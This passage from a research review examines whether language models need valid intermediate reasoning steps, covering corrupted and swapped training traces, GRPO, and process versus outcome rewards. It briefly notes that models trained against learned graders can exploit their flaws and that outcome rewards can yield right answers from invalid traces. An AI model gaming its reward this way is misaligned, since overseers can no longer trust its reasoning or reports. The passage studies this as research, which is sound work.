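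The taxonomy by Abdollahi and colleagues describes how wrong outputs arise, but it cannot show how often a model recovers from a wrong step, because they annotated only failures and left about 18,800 traces with correct results unexamined. Suppose 100 traces contain a wrong value and 90 of them still reach the right output. A researcher who reads only the failures will see the other ten and may conclude that a wrong value always leads to a wrong output.

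### Right outputs without the right states

In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models on both the outputs and the intermediate values of programs. They collected 60 programming problems, most with several programs that do the same job in different ways. A model got credit for a problem only if it predicted the output correctly for every program and every test input. Models also answered separate questions about intermediate states, such as the value of a variable in the second pass through a loop.

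| Model and prompt | Problems with every output right | Intermediate questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct answer | 84.6% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5, step by step | 87.9% | 64.9% |
| o3, direct answer | 83.5% | 9.7% |
| o3, step by step | 82.4% | 67.6% |

Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution" and argue that models often produce correct outputs while inventing the states in between. The test does not fully support this claim, because the questions about states were separate from the task of predicting the output. A model can recognise a sorting function and correctly predict that it turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3] without following any of the swaps. Failing a later question about the second swap would not show that the model relied on a wrong swap to get the output.

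The scores are also puzzling. With step-by-step prompts, seven of the eight models answered between 63% and 68% of the intermediate questions correctly, even though their scores for outputs ranged from 34% to 88%. This could happen if roughly a third of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, although human experts had reviewed them. With direct prompts, the older Claude 3.7 answered 62% of the intermediate questions correctly, far more than o3, but got every output right on only 12% of the problems. O3's low score may therefore partly reflect how it responded to that prompt.

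Another approach makes the states part of the trace. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) inserts print statements into a program, for example after a loop ends or before a function returns. The model must predict each printed value before it predicts the output, and a Python interpreter supplies the true values. In the `largest` function, a print statement after the loop would require the model to predict the value of `best` at that point.

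During training, the model earns credit for each correct value, and more credit if later values are also correct. One part of the reward for the value at checkpoint *i* is

r × (1 + share of later checkpoints that are correct)

where r is 1 for a correct value and 0 for a wrong one. If a run has three checkpoints and the model gets only the middle one wrong, they earn 1.5, 0 and 1. If it gets all three right, they earn 2, 2 and 1. A reward for the final output alone would not distinguish these two runs if both ended correctly.

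A model with 7 billion parameters trained in this way scored 91.1% on CRUXEval, which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions. CodeReasoner-7B, an earlier model whose training focused on final outputs, scored 86.0%. On REval, which also tests intermediate states, the scores were 82.9% and 72.3%. These results are good evidence that the method works, but they compare two complete training recipes, so checking intermediate values may not account for the whole gain. A model can also still earn credit for a correct output after a wrong intermediate value, so the reward does not rule out right answers from flawed reasoning, although Wang and colleagues say that checking each step effectively does.

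In an example from *ExecVerify* (2026), a model trained only on inputs and outputs overlooked a condition that should have skipped part of a loop, and described operations that the program never performed. A model trained with rewards for intermediate states applied the condition correctly. This is a selected example, so it does not indicate how common the fault is.

Predicting exact program states is not clearly better than reasoning in ordinary prose. *CWM* (2025) describes a model that can predict a program run line by line, with more than 96% of its intermediate predictions exactly right. On CRUXEval output prediction, this method was competitive with letting the model reason freely.

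### The program and the prose before it

The claim that code needs correct steps is strongest when the steps are the lines of the program itself. A wrong line is harmless if no permitted input causes it to run, or if later lines always remove its effect. Otherwise, the program will produce a wrong result for some input, whether or not a test includes that input. A program can therefore pass its tests and still contain wrong steps, so a user who needs it to work on other inputs has reason to inspect the code or test it further.

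The claim is weaker for the prose in a reasoning trace. A computer never runs this prose, so a false statement in it can damage the program only by influencing the code the model writes. Reasoning clearly helps on hard programming problems, and a requirement missed in a plan can easily become a missing feature. But none of the code-generation studies here measured how often false statements in a raw trace lead to faulty programs.

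Unlike code generation, simulating a program run requires the model to calculate the program's values in its written steps, so a wrong value is as harmful to the final answer as in any other serial calculation. A model that can run the code can avoid this risk.

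## Training experiments with deliberately wrong traces

To test whether learning from correct steps makes a model better at finding answers, researchers train copies of it on the same problems with the same correct answers, and change only the traces in between. For the rolls problem, the training examples might look like this:

| Type of trace | Text between problem and answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
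| None | | 15 |
| Correct | 6 × 4 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15 | 15 |
| Corrupted | 6 × 4 = 26; 26 − 9 = 17 | 15 |
| Swapped | 60 ÷ 2 = 30; 30 + 5 = 35 | 15 |

The swapped trace is a correct solution to some other problem. The researchers then test each trained copy on new problems and measure its answer accuracy and the validity of its traces separately. If models need correct steps, the copy trained on correct traces should have the highest answer accuracy. If a copy trained on wrong traces is just as accurate, and both beat the copy trained without traces, then traces must help for some reason other than being correct.

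So far, nearly all the models in these experiments have been small, with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters, and they learned narrow tasks such as solving mazes or school arithmetic. The results may not carry over to models like o3, which learned from far more varied material.

### Checking a trace by machine

Two of the studies chose problems for which a program can check every step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The correct traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives each cell n a score:

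f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and h(n) is the distance from the cell to the goal if there were no walls. A* repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest score, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal. In a corridor that runs from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the trace would be:

1. Create (0, 0) with g = 0 and h = 2.
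2. Close (0, 0).
3. Create (1, 0) with g = 1 and h = 1.
4. Close (1, 0).
5. Create (2, 0) with g = 2 and h = 0.
6. Close (2, 0).

The checker replays these operations on its own two lists. It rejects a trace that contains a malformed line, enters a wall, creates a cell that does not touch the last closed one, or closes a cell that is not on the open list. Without line 3, for example, the trace above would fail at line 4. A valid trace must also reach the goal and produce the same route that the model gives as its answer. The checker checks the route separately and counts it as correct if every move is legal and the last one ends at the goal, even if a shorter route exists.

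Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems. One problem states, in a different order:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea. (The ileum is part of the intestine.)
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

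The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The correct trace has five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per salt marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per salt marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

The walruses are irrelevant to the answer. The checker requires a trace to define each quantity before using it, compute it from the right inputs, get the arithmetic right and end with the quantity in the question. Suppose the model added ilea to manatees at step 4, instead of ilea to salivary glands. The sum would still be 21 + 18, but the checker would reject the step because it should add only a manatee's organs. The checker's one gap is that it doesn't check how a step combines quantities, so a few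 traces pass but still end in a wrong answer.

### Invalid traces from models trained on valid ones

Both groups first trained models on correct traces only, then tested them on problems harder than any in training. Such problems are out of distribution, meaning they differ systematically from the training problems.

| Test problems | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
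| Mazes, A* trace of 1,000–3,500 tokens (as in training) | 67.8% | 12.1% |
| Mazes, 3,500–4,000 tokens | 35.0% | 38.3% |
| Mazes, 4,000–4,500 tokens | 16.2% | 48.2% |
| Word problems, 15 operations (the most in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| Word problems, 20 operations | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| Word problems, 23 operations | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column gives a percentage of right answers only. Almost all right answers to familiar word problems followed a valid trace, but nearly a third of those to the hardest problems followed an invalid one, even though the model had never seen an invalid trace in training.

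The model was still much more likely to answer correctly after a valid trace. By Puduppully and colleagues' counts for problems with 23 operations, it answered correctly after 94% of valid traces (1,626 of 1,735) but only 32% of invalid ones (750 of 2,361). The theory did not specify this second rate. It is partly luck, since a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

The 750 right answers with invalid traces had survived in several ways. In 352 cases, the checker could not parse the trace, for example because the trace used a symbol it had never defined. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantity but got the right value, as in the manatee example. In 119 cases, the trace contained a wrong value that a later step multiplied by zero. In 20 more, a wrong value fed into the final calculation but made no difference to the result. One of these traces computed a quantity x as 15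 when it should have been 6. The final answer was

9 × ((x + 5) − x) = 45

which becomes 22 modulo 23, whatever x is. In the last few cases, the trace never used the wrong value again or had some other mismatch. So the checker found a definite wrong value behind only about 6% of all right answers at this level, although the traces that it could not parse may have contained more. Most of the invalid traces were sloppy derivations, not calculations that had gone numerically wrong.

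### Traces from another problem

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. In the swapped condition, each training example contained a maze, the A* trace of a different maze, and then the correct route through the first maze.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No trace | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
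| Without loops | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same type | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Caves | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They wrote searches of mazes that did not match the one they were given, then usually gave a correct route. When trained on mazes with random walls, they gave correct routes more often than models trained on correct traces, by more than 30 percentage points both on the same type of maze and on caves. In a second training run from a different random starting point, the gap on the same type of maze was 22 points.

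Part of this gap may arise because correct traces are hard to write. Across all five types of test maze, the first error was a malformed line in 31% of responses from the model trained on correct random-wall traces, compared with 4% after training on swapped traces. A model trained on correct traces has to follow the maze's actual walls for thousands of tokens, while one trained on swapped traces only has to write a search that looks plausible for some maze. Many of the traces from the model trained on correct ones reached the limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a valid route.

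The researchers also mixed the two kinds of trace, using a smaller set of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped and 60.0% with three quarters swapped. When all the traces were swapped, accuracy was at least as high as with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent but don't need to be correct. The lower accuracy with mixed traces also suggests that models use the content of correct traces, since replacing some of them should have made little difference if models ignored it.

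Word problems gave a very different result:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
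| 100% shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

Swapped traces were no better than no trace, and on problems of moderate length they were worse. At ten operations, accuracy was 37% with swapped traces, 58% with no trace and 100% with correct traces. The 81.7% is high only because most of the problems in that column are short. In one of them, a shark has as many bones of one kind as a bass has of another, and the bass has 11. The model wrote three lines about the ingredients of canned peas and canned broth, all equal to 0, and answered 11. It could evidently solve a problem this small without writing any relevant steps.

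To make the shuffled traces, the researchers shuffled together the tokens of each trace's first sentences and left the rest intact. Shuffling 10% of the sentences, which scrambled 21% of the tokens, did not reduce accuracy, although none of the resulting traces was valid. Shuffling 30% reduced accuracy considerably, but accuracy on 15-operation problems was still three times the level without traces. With heavier shuffling, accuracy eventually fell below the level without traces.

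A scrambled block is unreadable, but it still contains names and values from the problem that later sentences can use. In one trace, the first readable sentence after the block sets a quantity equal to B, which is 13. This is close to the theoretical case of a trace that carries the state of a computation in a form people cannot follow. A swapped trace, by contrast, contains no information about the problem. This difference suggests that, on long word problems, a trace has to contain the right information but does not have to be a valid derivation.

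### Why the mazes and the word problems disagree

These two studies have some authors in common and use nearly the same design, yet swapped traces raised accuracy from 10% to 83% on mazes and lowered it from 88% to 82% on word problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the two tasks are hard for different reasons. A word problem with more operations needs a longer chain of dependent calculations, and a model can do only a limited number of these in one pass. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout but the same 30 × 30 grid, so they did not necessarily need a longer chain.

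This is a good explanation for why accuracy on word problems falls sharply as the problems get longer, but it does not explain why swapped traces helped so much on familiar mazes, where they cannot have supplied any part of the route. A model that solves 83% of mazes after writing an irrelevant search must find the route either inside the network or while writing out the moves. A maze answer is a long list of moves, so the model can do some of the work as it writes them, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number.

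The copy trained without traces scored only 10%, which is strange if a small model can find the route without a relevant trace. The additional tokens may have given the model trained with traces more room for computation. Or the long traces may have taught it during training how the grid works, which the other copy failed to learn from routes alone. Training another copy on meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations.

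An experiment in the appendix of *Beyond Semantics* favours the explanation that the problem lies in training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with about 20 times as many parameters, on 50,000 mazes without loops. They wrote the A* traces in structured English.

| Training traces | Same type | Long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
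| Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with those from the small models, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy far above the untrained model's 1.3%. But training without traces raised it just as much, so the swapped traces added nothing, as in the word problems. On caves, they lowered accuracy substantially compared with training without traces. Correct traces clearly helped on mazes with long corridors. The researchers warn that Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before, which would make the version trained without traces look unusually good.

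The disagreement is therefore mostly between the experiments on small maze models trained from scratch and the other experiments. The maze models most likely needed some long, regular text to learn the task, but the search in that text did not have to be correct. This result is informative about training, but it is weak evidence that a pretrained reasoning model would do equally well with irrelevant steps.

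### Wrong traces in ordinary language

Pretrained language models start with more knowledge, and their traces are harder to corrupt cleanly. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models to answer questions about short texts. One question is where a person was working while also employed by a university in 1965–66. According to the text, the person worked at a museum from 1964 to 1975. A correct trace gives the type of question and quotes the relevant fact, while a wrong trace gives another type and quotes an irrelevant fact but is still followed by the correct answer.

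| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping dates) | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
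| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on wrong traces beat training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and lost in four. The paper's conclusion that wrong traces do not necessarily reduce accuracy is fair, but wrong traces gave the best results only on CoTemp with the two smaller models. The test is also weak, because training without any trace beat training on correct traces in five of the seven comparisons, and when correct traces do not help, the failure of wrong ones to help shows little.

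Training on wrong facts did not always stop models from quoting the right ones. On CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B quoted the right fact 74% of the time after training on wrong facts, compared with 79% after training on right ones. On bAbI, models trained on wrong facts never quoted the right ones, and Llama-3.2-1B's answer accuracy was 8 points lower than after training on correct traces.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) corrupted arithmetic in a more controlled way and got a clearer result. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They first sorted a model's real mistakes into six types, such as miscalculating, using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. A program then inserted mistakes of these types into correct solutions and carried their effects through the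 remaining steps.

In one problem, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of those students have black hair, and 6 students have both. The correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12 and 12 × 3/2 = 18. If the program changes the division in the second step to multiplication, the solution becomes 12 × 3 × 2 = 72. The researchers varied the type of mistake, its position (the first or last equation), the share of corrupted examples (from 10% to 100%) and whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. Together with one uncorrupted set, this gave

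6 × 2 × 10 × 3 + 1 = 361

training sets. As the share of corrupted examples rose to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%. (These figures count a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts is right.) A mistake in the first equation did more harm than one in the last. Wrong traces with right answers lowered accuracy the least, and right traces with wrong answers lowered it the most. Much of the average drop therefore came from wrong answers in the training data, not from wrong steps alone.

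#### Mistakes that models make themselves

Natural mistakes are often milder than artificial ones. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, had Gemma-2-27B solve training problems many times and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right. They then trained smaller models on either set, or on solutions written by people. Unlike in most of the experiments above, the examples with wrong reasoning also ended in wrong answers. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

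| Task | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answer | Model solutions, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | None available | 16% | 36% |

Training on wrong model-written solutions worked better than training on correct human-written ones, but the two sets differ in who wrote them as well as in correctness. Chandra and colleagues argue that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. As evidence, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions to MATH problems. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%.

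The comparison between the two sets of model solutions is a better test of the effect of correctness. Models trained on solutions with right answers scored slightly higher on MATH and MBPP than those trained on solutions with wrong answers, and far higher on Countdown, where every operation has to be exact. On GSM8K, the models trained on wrong answers scored 2 points higher, but those training sets had only 594 examples each. The table shows each model's highest score at any point during training, which tends to inflate all of the results.

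The labels "right" and "wrong" refer only to the final answers. The researchers read ten of Gemma's solutions from each set. Six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems, and four of the ten with right answers had faulty reasoning. One of those four counted the same group of courses three times, 3 + 3 + 3, and happened to reach the correct total of 9. The two sets therefore differed less in reasoning quality than their labels suggest.

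To get thoroughly wrong reasoning, the researchers asked Gemma for it. One problem says that 32 gallons of lemonade need 24 lemons and asks how many lemons 4 gallons need. The answer is 3, but the flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4 and arrives at 9.26. Mixing such solutions with those that had right answers lowered accuracy on MATH steadily:

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
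|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Gemma-2-2B | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

The model solved 12% of these problems before any training, so training on nonsense solutions made it worse. Those solutions also had wrong answers, and the experiment does not separate the effect of bad reasoning from the effect of wrong answers. But training on solutions with ordinary mistakes led to 19%, which is 11 points higher than training on nonsense. Since both sets had wrong answers, the difference must come mainly from how bad the reasoning and answers were.

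Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, report that training on incorrect samples or removing typical reasoning words had little effect on performance, while the structure of the trace was critical. They use "structure" to mean the reflection, backtracking and checking that run through a long trace. A long trace with a wrong answer can still contain many good examples of these and many correct steps, so the result does not imply that a model could learn equally well from nonsense.

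A trace with a right answer can also contain parts that make poor training material. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 4,780 mathematical traces with right answers and had a language model delete everything after the point where the reasoning already supported the answer, leaving the rest unchanged. Models trained on the shortened traces did better than models trained on the originals.

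### Reinforcement learning after training on wrong traces

Reasoning models are usually fine-tuned first and then trained with reinforcement learning, often with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO samples several attempts at each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. If all eight are wrong, they all score exactly the average, so GRPO doesn't make any of them more likely.

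Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to their small maze models, using 10,000 new mazes of the type each model had trained on:

| Earlier training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Valid traces among right answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97% | 98% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
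| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy rose in every case, but trace validity did not. For the model trained on correct random-wall traces, the share of all test mazes with both a correct route and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%. The model had therefore lost some of its ability to write valid searches, as well as adding new solutions with invalid traces. Across the five types of test maze, the share of responses whose first error was closing a cell that was not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%. An outcome reward does nothing to preserve validity, but GRPO does not always reduce it, since the model trained on mazes without loops kept its traces almost entirely valid.

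GRPO also reversed most of the accuracy loss from corrupted arithmetic. Misra and colleagues took the models they had trained on the 361 sets and gave each the same GRPO training on the original GSM8K problems, with correct reference answers. Accuracy reached about 60% regardless of how much of the earlier data had been corrupted. The worst result was 1.8 points below the 60.7% reached after training on uncorrupted solutions. Before GRPO, the worst corrupted set had lowered accuracy by 43.6 points, leaving the model with almost no right answers.

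The researchers then replaced the GSM8K solutions with three-line examples. In one, the question is 655 + 115, and both the trace and the answer give the sum as 26. After training on eight such examples and then GRPO, the model scored 69.3%, well above the result with thousands of correct solutions. GRPO without earlier fine-tuning reached 35.0%.

The model cannot have learned arithmetic from the eight examples, because their sums were wrong. Misra and colleagues think it learned the form of a response from the examples and then learned to reason during GRPO. This is plausible, because the grader accepted answers only in an exact format, and the model trained with GRPO alone produced badly formatted traces. A model that rarely uses the required format gets little reward, even if it can solve the problems. With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained with GRPO alone got at least one right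 answer on 80.1% of problems, and the other models' lead shrank to less than 10 points.

The result does not mean that wrong sums are better than right ones. Eight examples with correct sums led to 60.9%, but correct and wrong sums gave similar results with other numbers of examples. The researchers suggest that thousands of full solutions may have made the model stick to one style of solution, so it explored less during GRPO.

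They also found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy before GRPO and its accuracy afterwards, and suggest that developers may not need to filter training traces so strictly for correct steps. But the models trained on GSM8K solutions all ended no more than about 2 points below the uncorrupted baseline, which left little variation to predict. The base model could already solve 22% of the problems on a single attempt, so GRPO had correct solutions to reinforce from the start, which it would not have on a task the model never solves by itself.

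The study measured final answers after GRPO but not the validity of the steps, so it did not establish whether a model with 60% or 69% accuracy on arithmetic problems had relearned correct reasoning. This is quite likely on problems with several dependent calculations. However, the maze models also recovered or improved their accuracy under GRPO, and some of them did so without writing any valid traces.

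## Rewarding correct steps compared with rewarding correct answers

GRPO needs a score for every attempt at a problem. In the maze and arithmetic experiments, the score depended only on the final answer, but it can also depend on the steps. If a model needs valid steps to reach right answers, rewarding valid steps should raise its answer accuracy as well as the validity of its traces. Some studies have measured both, and one does not always improve when the other does.

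### Scoring answers and scoring steps

An outcome reward is easy to compute for a problem with a reference answer. A program extracts the model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Version D of the rolls problem therefore gets 1 even though its steps are wrong.

A process reward usually comes from a process reward model, a language model trained to estimate the probability q that a step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reward for step t as

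r_t = log q_t

A step earns 0 if the grader is certain it is correct, and a negative number if the grader has doubts. Suppose the grader gives both calculations in version B a 0.98 probability of being correct, and the two in version D probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10. B then earns −0.04 in total and D earns −5.3, so B gets the higher process reward even though its stated answer is wrong.

Such a grader learns from labelled steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes two main sources of labels. People can mark each step as right or wrong, or a program can have a model continue from the step several times and check whether it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, for example, the step might score 0.75. This score measures how useful the step is for reaching the answer, not whether the step is valid, so a "process reward" can reward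 an incorrect step.

Both kinds of score can be used for selection or training. In selection, a model writes many solutions to one problem and a grader picks the best, but the model stays the same. New problems come without a reference answer, so an outcome grader has to predict whether each answer is right. In training, the score changes the model, which then writes different solutions. A grader that works well for selection can fail in training, because the model learns to produce whatever text the grader overrates.

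### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compares two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One copy generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with correct final answers, and repeated the cycle. The other copy trained on solutions written by people. The researchers call the second method process-based because it teaches every step, although no grader scores the steps.

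They also trained two graders to select solutions. An answer-trained grader learned from whether each solution's final answer was right. A step-trained grader learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. Each model wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a vote or a grader selected one. For each system, human raters then checked the steps of 200 solutions with right answers.

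| Trained on | Selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own right answers | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two copies gave almost the same share of wrong answers, but the copy trained on its own right answers had a much higher rate of faulty steps. Asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses 6 a day, that copy wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and correctly answered 12. The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The two rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters rejected it, and 31.7% and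 18.0% if one rejection is enough.

The answer-trained grader reduced step errors nearly as much as the step-trained one. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

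The researchers also used both graders to train the copy that had imitated people. The results were again similar. Training with the answer-trained grader led to 12.7% wrong answers and 3.4% faulty steps, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% when training with the step-trained one.

The following year, a group at OpenAI found a clear advantage for step labels, but only in selection. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions and trained a grader based on GPT-4. They deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. To score a solution, they multiplied the probabilities of its steps:

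score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

This applies the compounding formula to the grader's estimates instead of true accuracies. It slightly penalises long solutions, since 50 steps estimated at 0.99 each give a total score of only 0.61. The answer-trained grader gave each solution a single score at its last token.

The step-trained grader picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH when choosing from 1,860 solutions to each problem. The answer-trained grader did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the step-trained grader as the number of solutions increased. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, the step-trained grader scored 72.9%, the answer-trained grader 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

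The two large graders had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small graders on identical solutions, using the large step-trained grader instead of people to label them. The graders trained on step labels still did better. The researchers also tried giving each solution a single label, "correct" only if the large grader accepted every step. Graders trained this way chose better than graders trained on final answers. Answer labels are therefore weaker partly because a bad solution can get a good label, as in version D.

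Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the DeepMind result mainly to having many more step labels. In their own data, training on a few step labels also led to performance similar to training on many answer labels. They judged the selected solutions only by their final answers, so the study shows that the quality of the steps helps predict whether the answer is correct. They did not test whether rewarding steps makes a model reason better.

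### DeepSeek-R1 and the guesses about o1

When OpenAI released o1, outsiders had to guess what its training had rewarded. In the December 2024 Interconnects post *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, the researcher Nathan Lambert listed four possibilities from a lecture by the computer scientist Sasha Rush: guessing and checking, process rewards, a search through possible steps, and learning to correct mistakes. Lambert had first thought that o1 used process rewards in training and a step-by-step search when answering, but in the post he argued that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could explain o1 without either.

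His revised account still left some room for feedback on steps. He suggested that OpenAI used language models to find where a failed trace went wrong and write a better next step, a method he called close in spirit to process rewards. He also thought process rewards might have helped create early training examples.

OpenAI has said that a model trained to develop its own chains of thought could do better than one trained on chains written by people, but it has not said whether the training rewarded correct answers, correct steps or both.

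DeepSeek was more open about its rewards. Its January 2025 report on R1 describes two for the first version, R1-Zero. The model earned an accuracy reward if its mathematical answer matched the reference or its program passed tests, and a format reward if it put its reasoning between set markers. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was valid. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and used learned reward models for questions without a checkable answer.

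DeepSeek had also tried process rewards and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It found steps in general reasoning hard to define and hard to check, since labels from models were unreliable and labels from people were too expensive at scale. The model could also exploit flaws in a learned grader, and retraining the grader took more computing power. DeepSeek still considered process reward models good at ranking finished solutions, but not worth the extra computing power in large-scale training.

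R1 made Lambert's second guess more plausible by showing that rewarding correct answers can produce long traces full of checks and corrections. But R1 is not evidence of what OpenAI did.

### Whether step labels are necessary in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that step labels give a learner only a limited advantage over a single score at the end. In their setting, a trace has H steps, each step has a fixed reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner sees n traces with their outcomes and fits a reward function whose estimated step rewards add up as closely as possible to those outcomes.

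Let J(π) be the average true total that a model π would earn, and Ĵ(π) the average according to the fitted rewards. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every π,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

M is the number of candidate reward functions, and the sign ≲ leaves out a constant factor. C, the coverage, is the largest ratio of how often π takes a given step in a given situation to how often the model that produced the data did. Quadrupling the data halves the bound, and doubling the number of steps raises it by a factor of 2.8. Learning from outcomes therefore needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards.

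The result depends on three assumptions: the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, the true reward function is among the candidates, and the data cover what the new model will do. The third is hard to satisfy for language models. If a "situation" means all the text so far, only one trace can lead to any given final step, so C can become enormous for long traces. A large C would also be a problem for learning from step rewards.

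More importantly, the step rewards in the theorem may be unrelated to validity. If the outcome is 1 for a right answer, a perfect fit can give every step 0 except the last, which earns 1 for stating the right answer. Such a fit would not penalize version D. The theorem suggests that developers may not need step labels to train for right answers, but it does not guarantee that the steps will be valid.

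Jia and colleagues also study scoring steps by a model's chance of success. They prove that it is safe to reward a step for how much it improves the expected result, but that rewarding it for the expected result itself can produce a worse model.

### How answer rewards can favour valid steps

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, ask directly what an answer reward does to the steps. They consider one problem and three quantities:

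- c is the share of the model's traces that are valid.
- a is the chance of a right answer after a valid trace.
- b is the chance of a right answer after an invalid trace.

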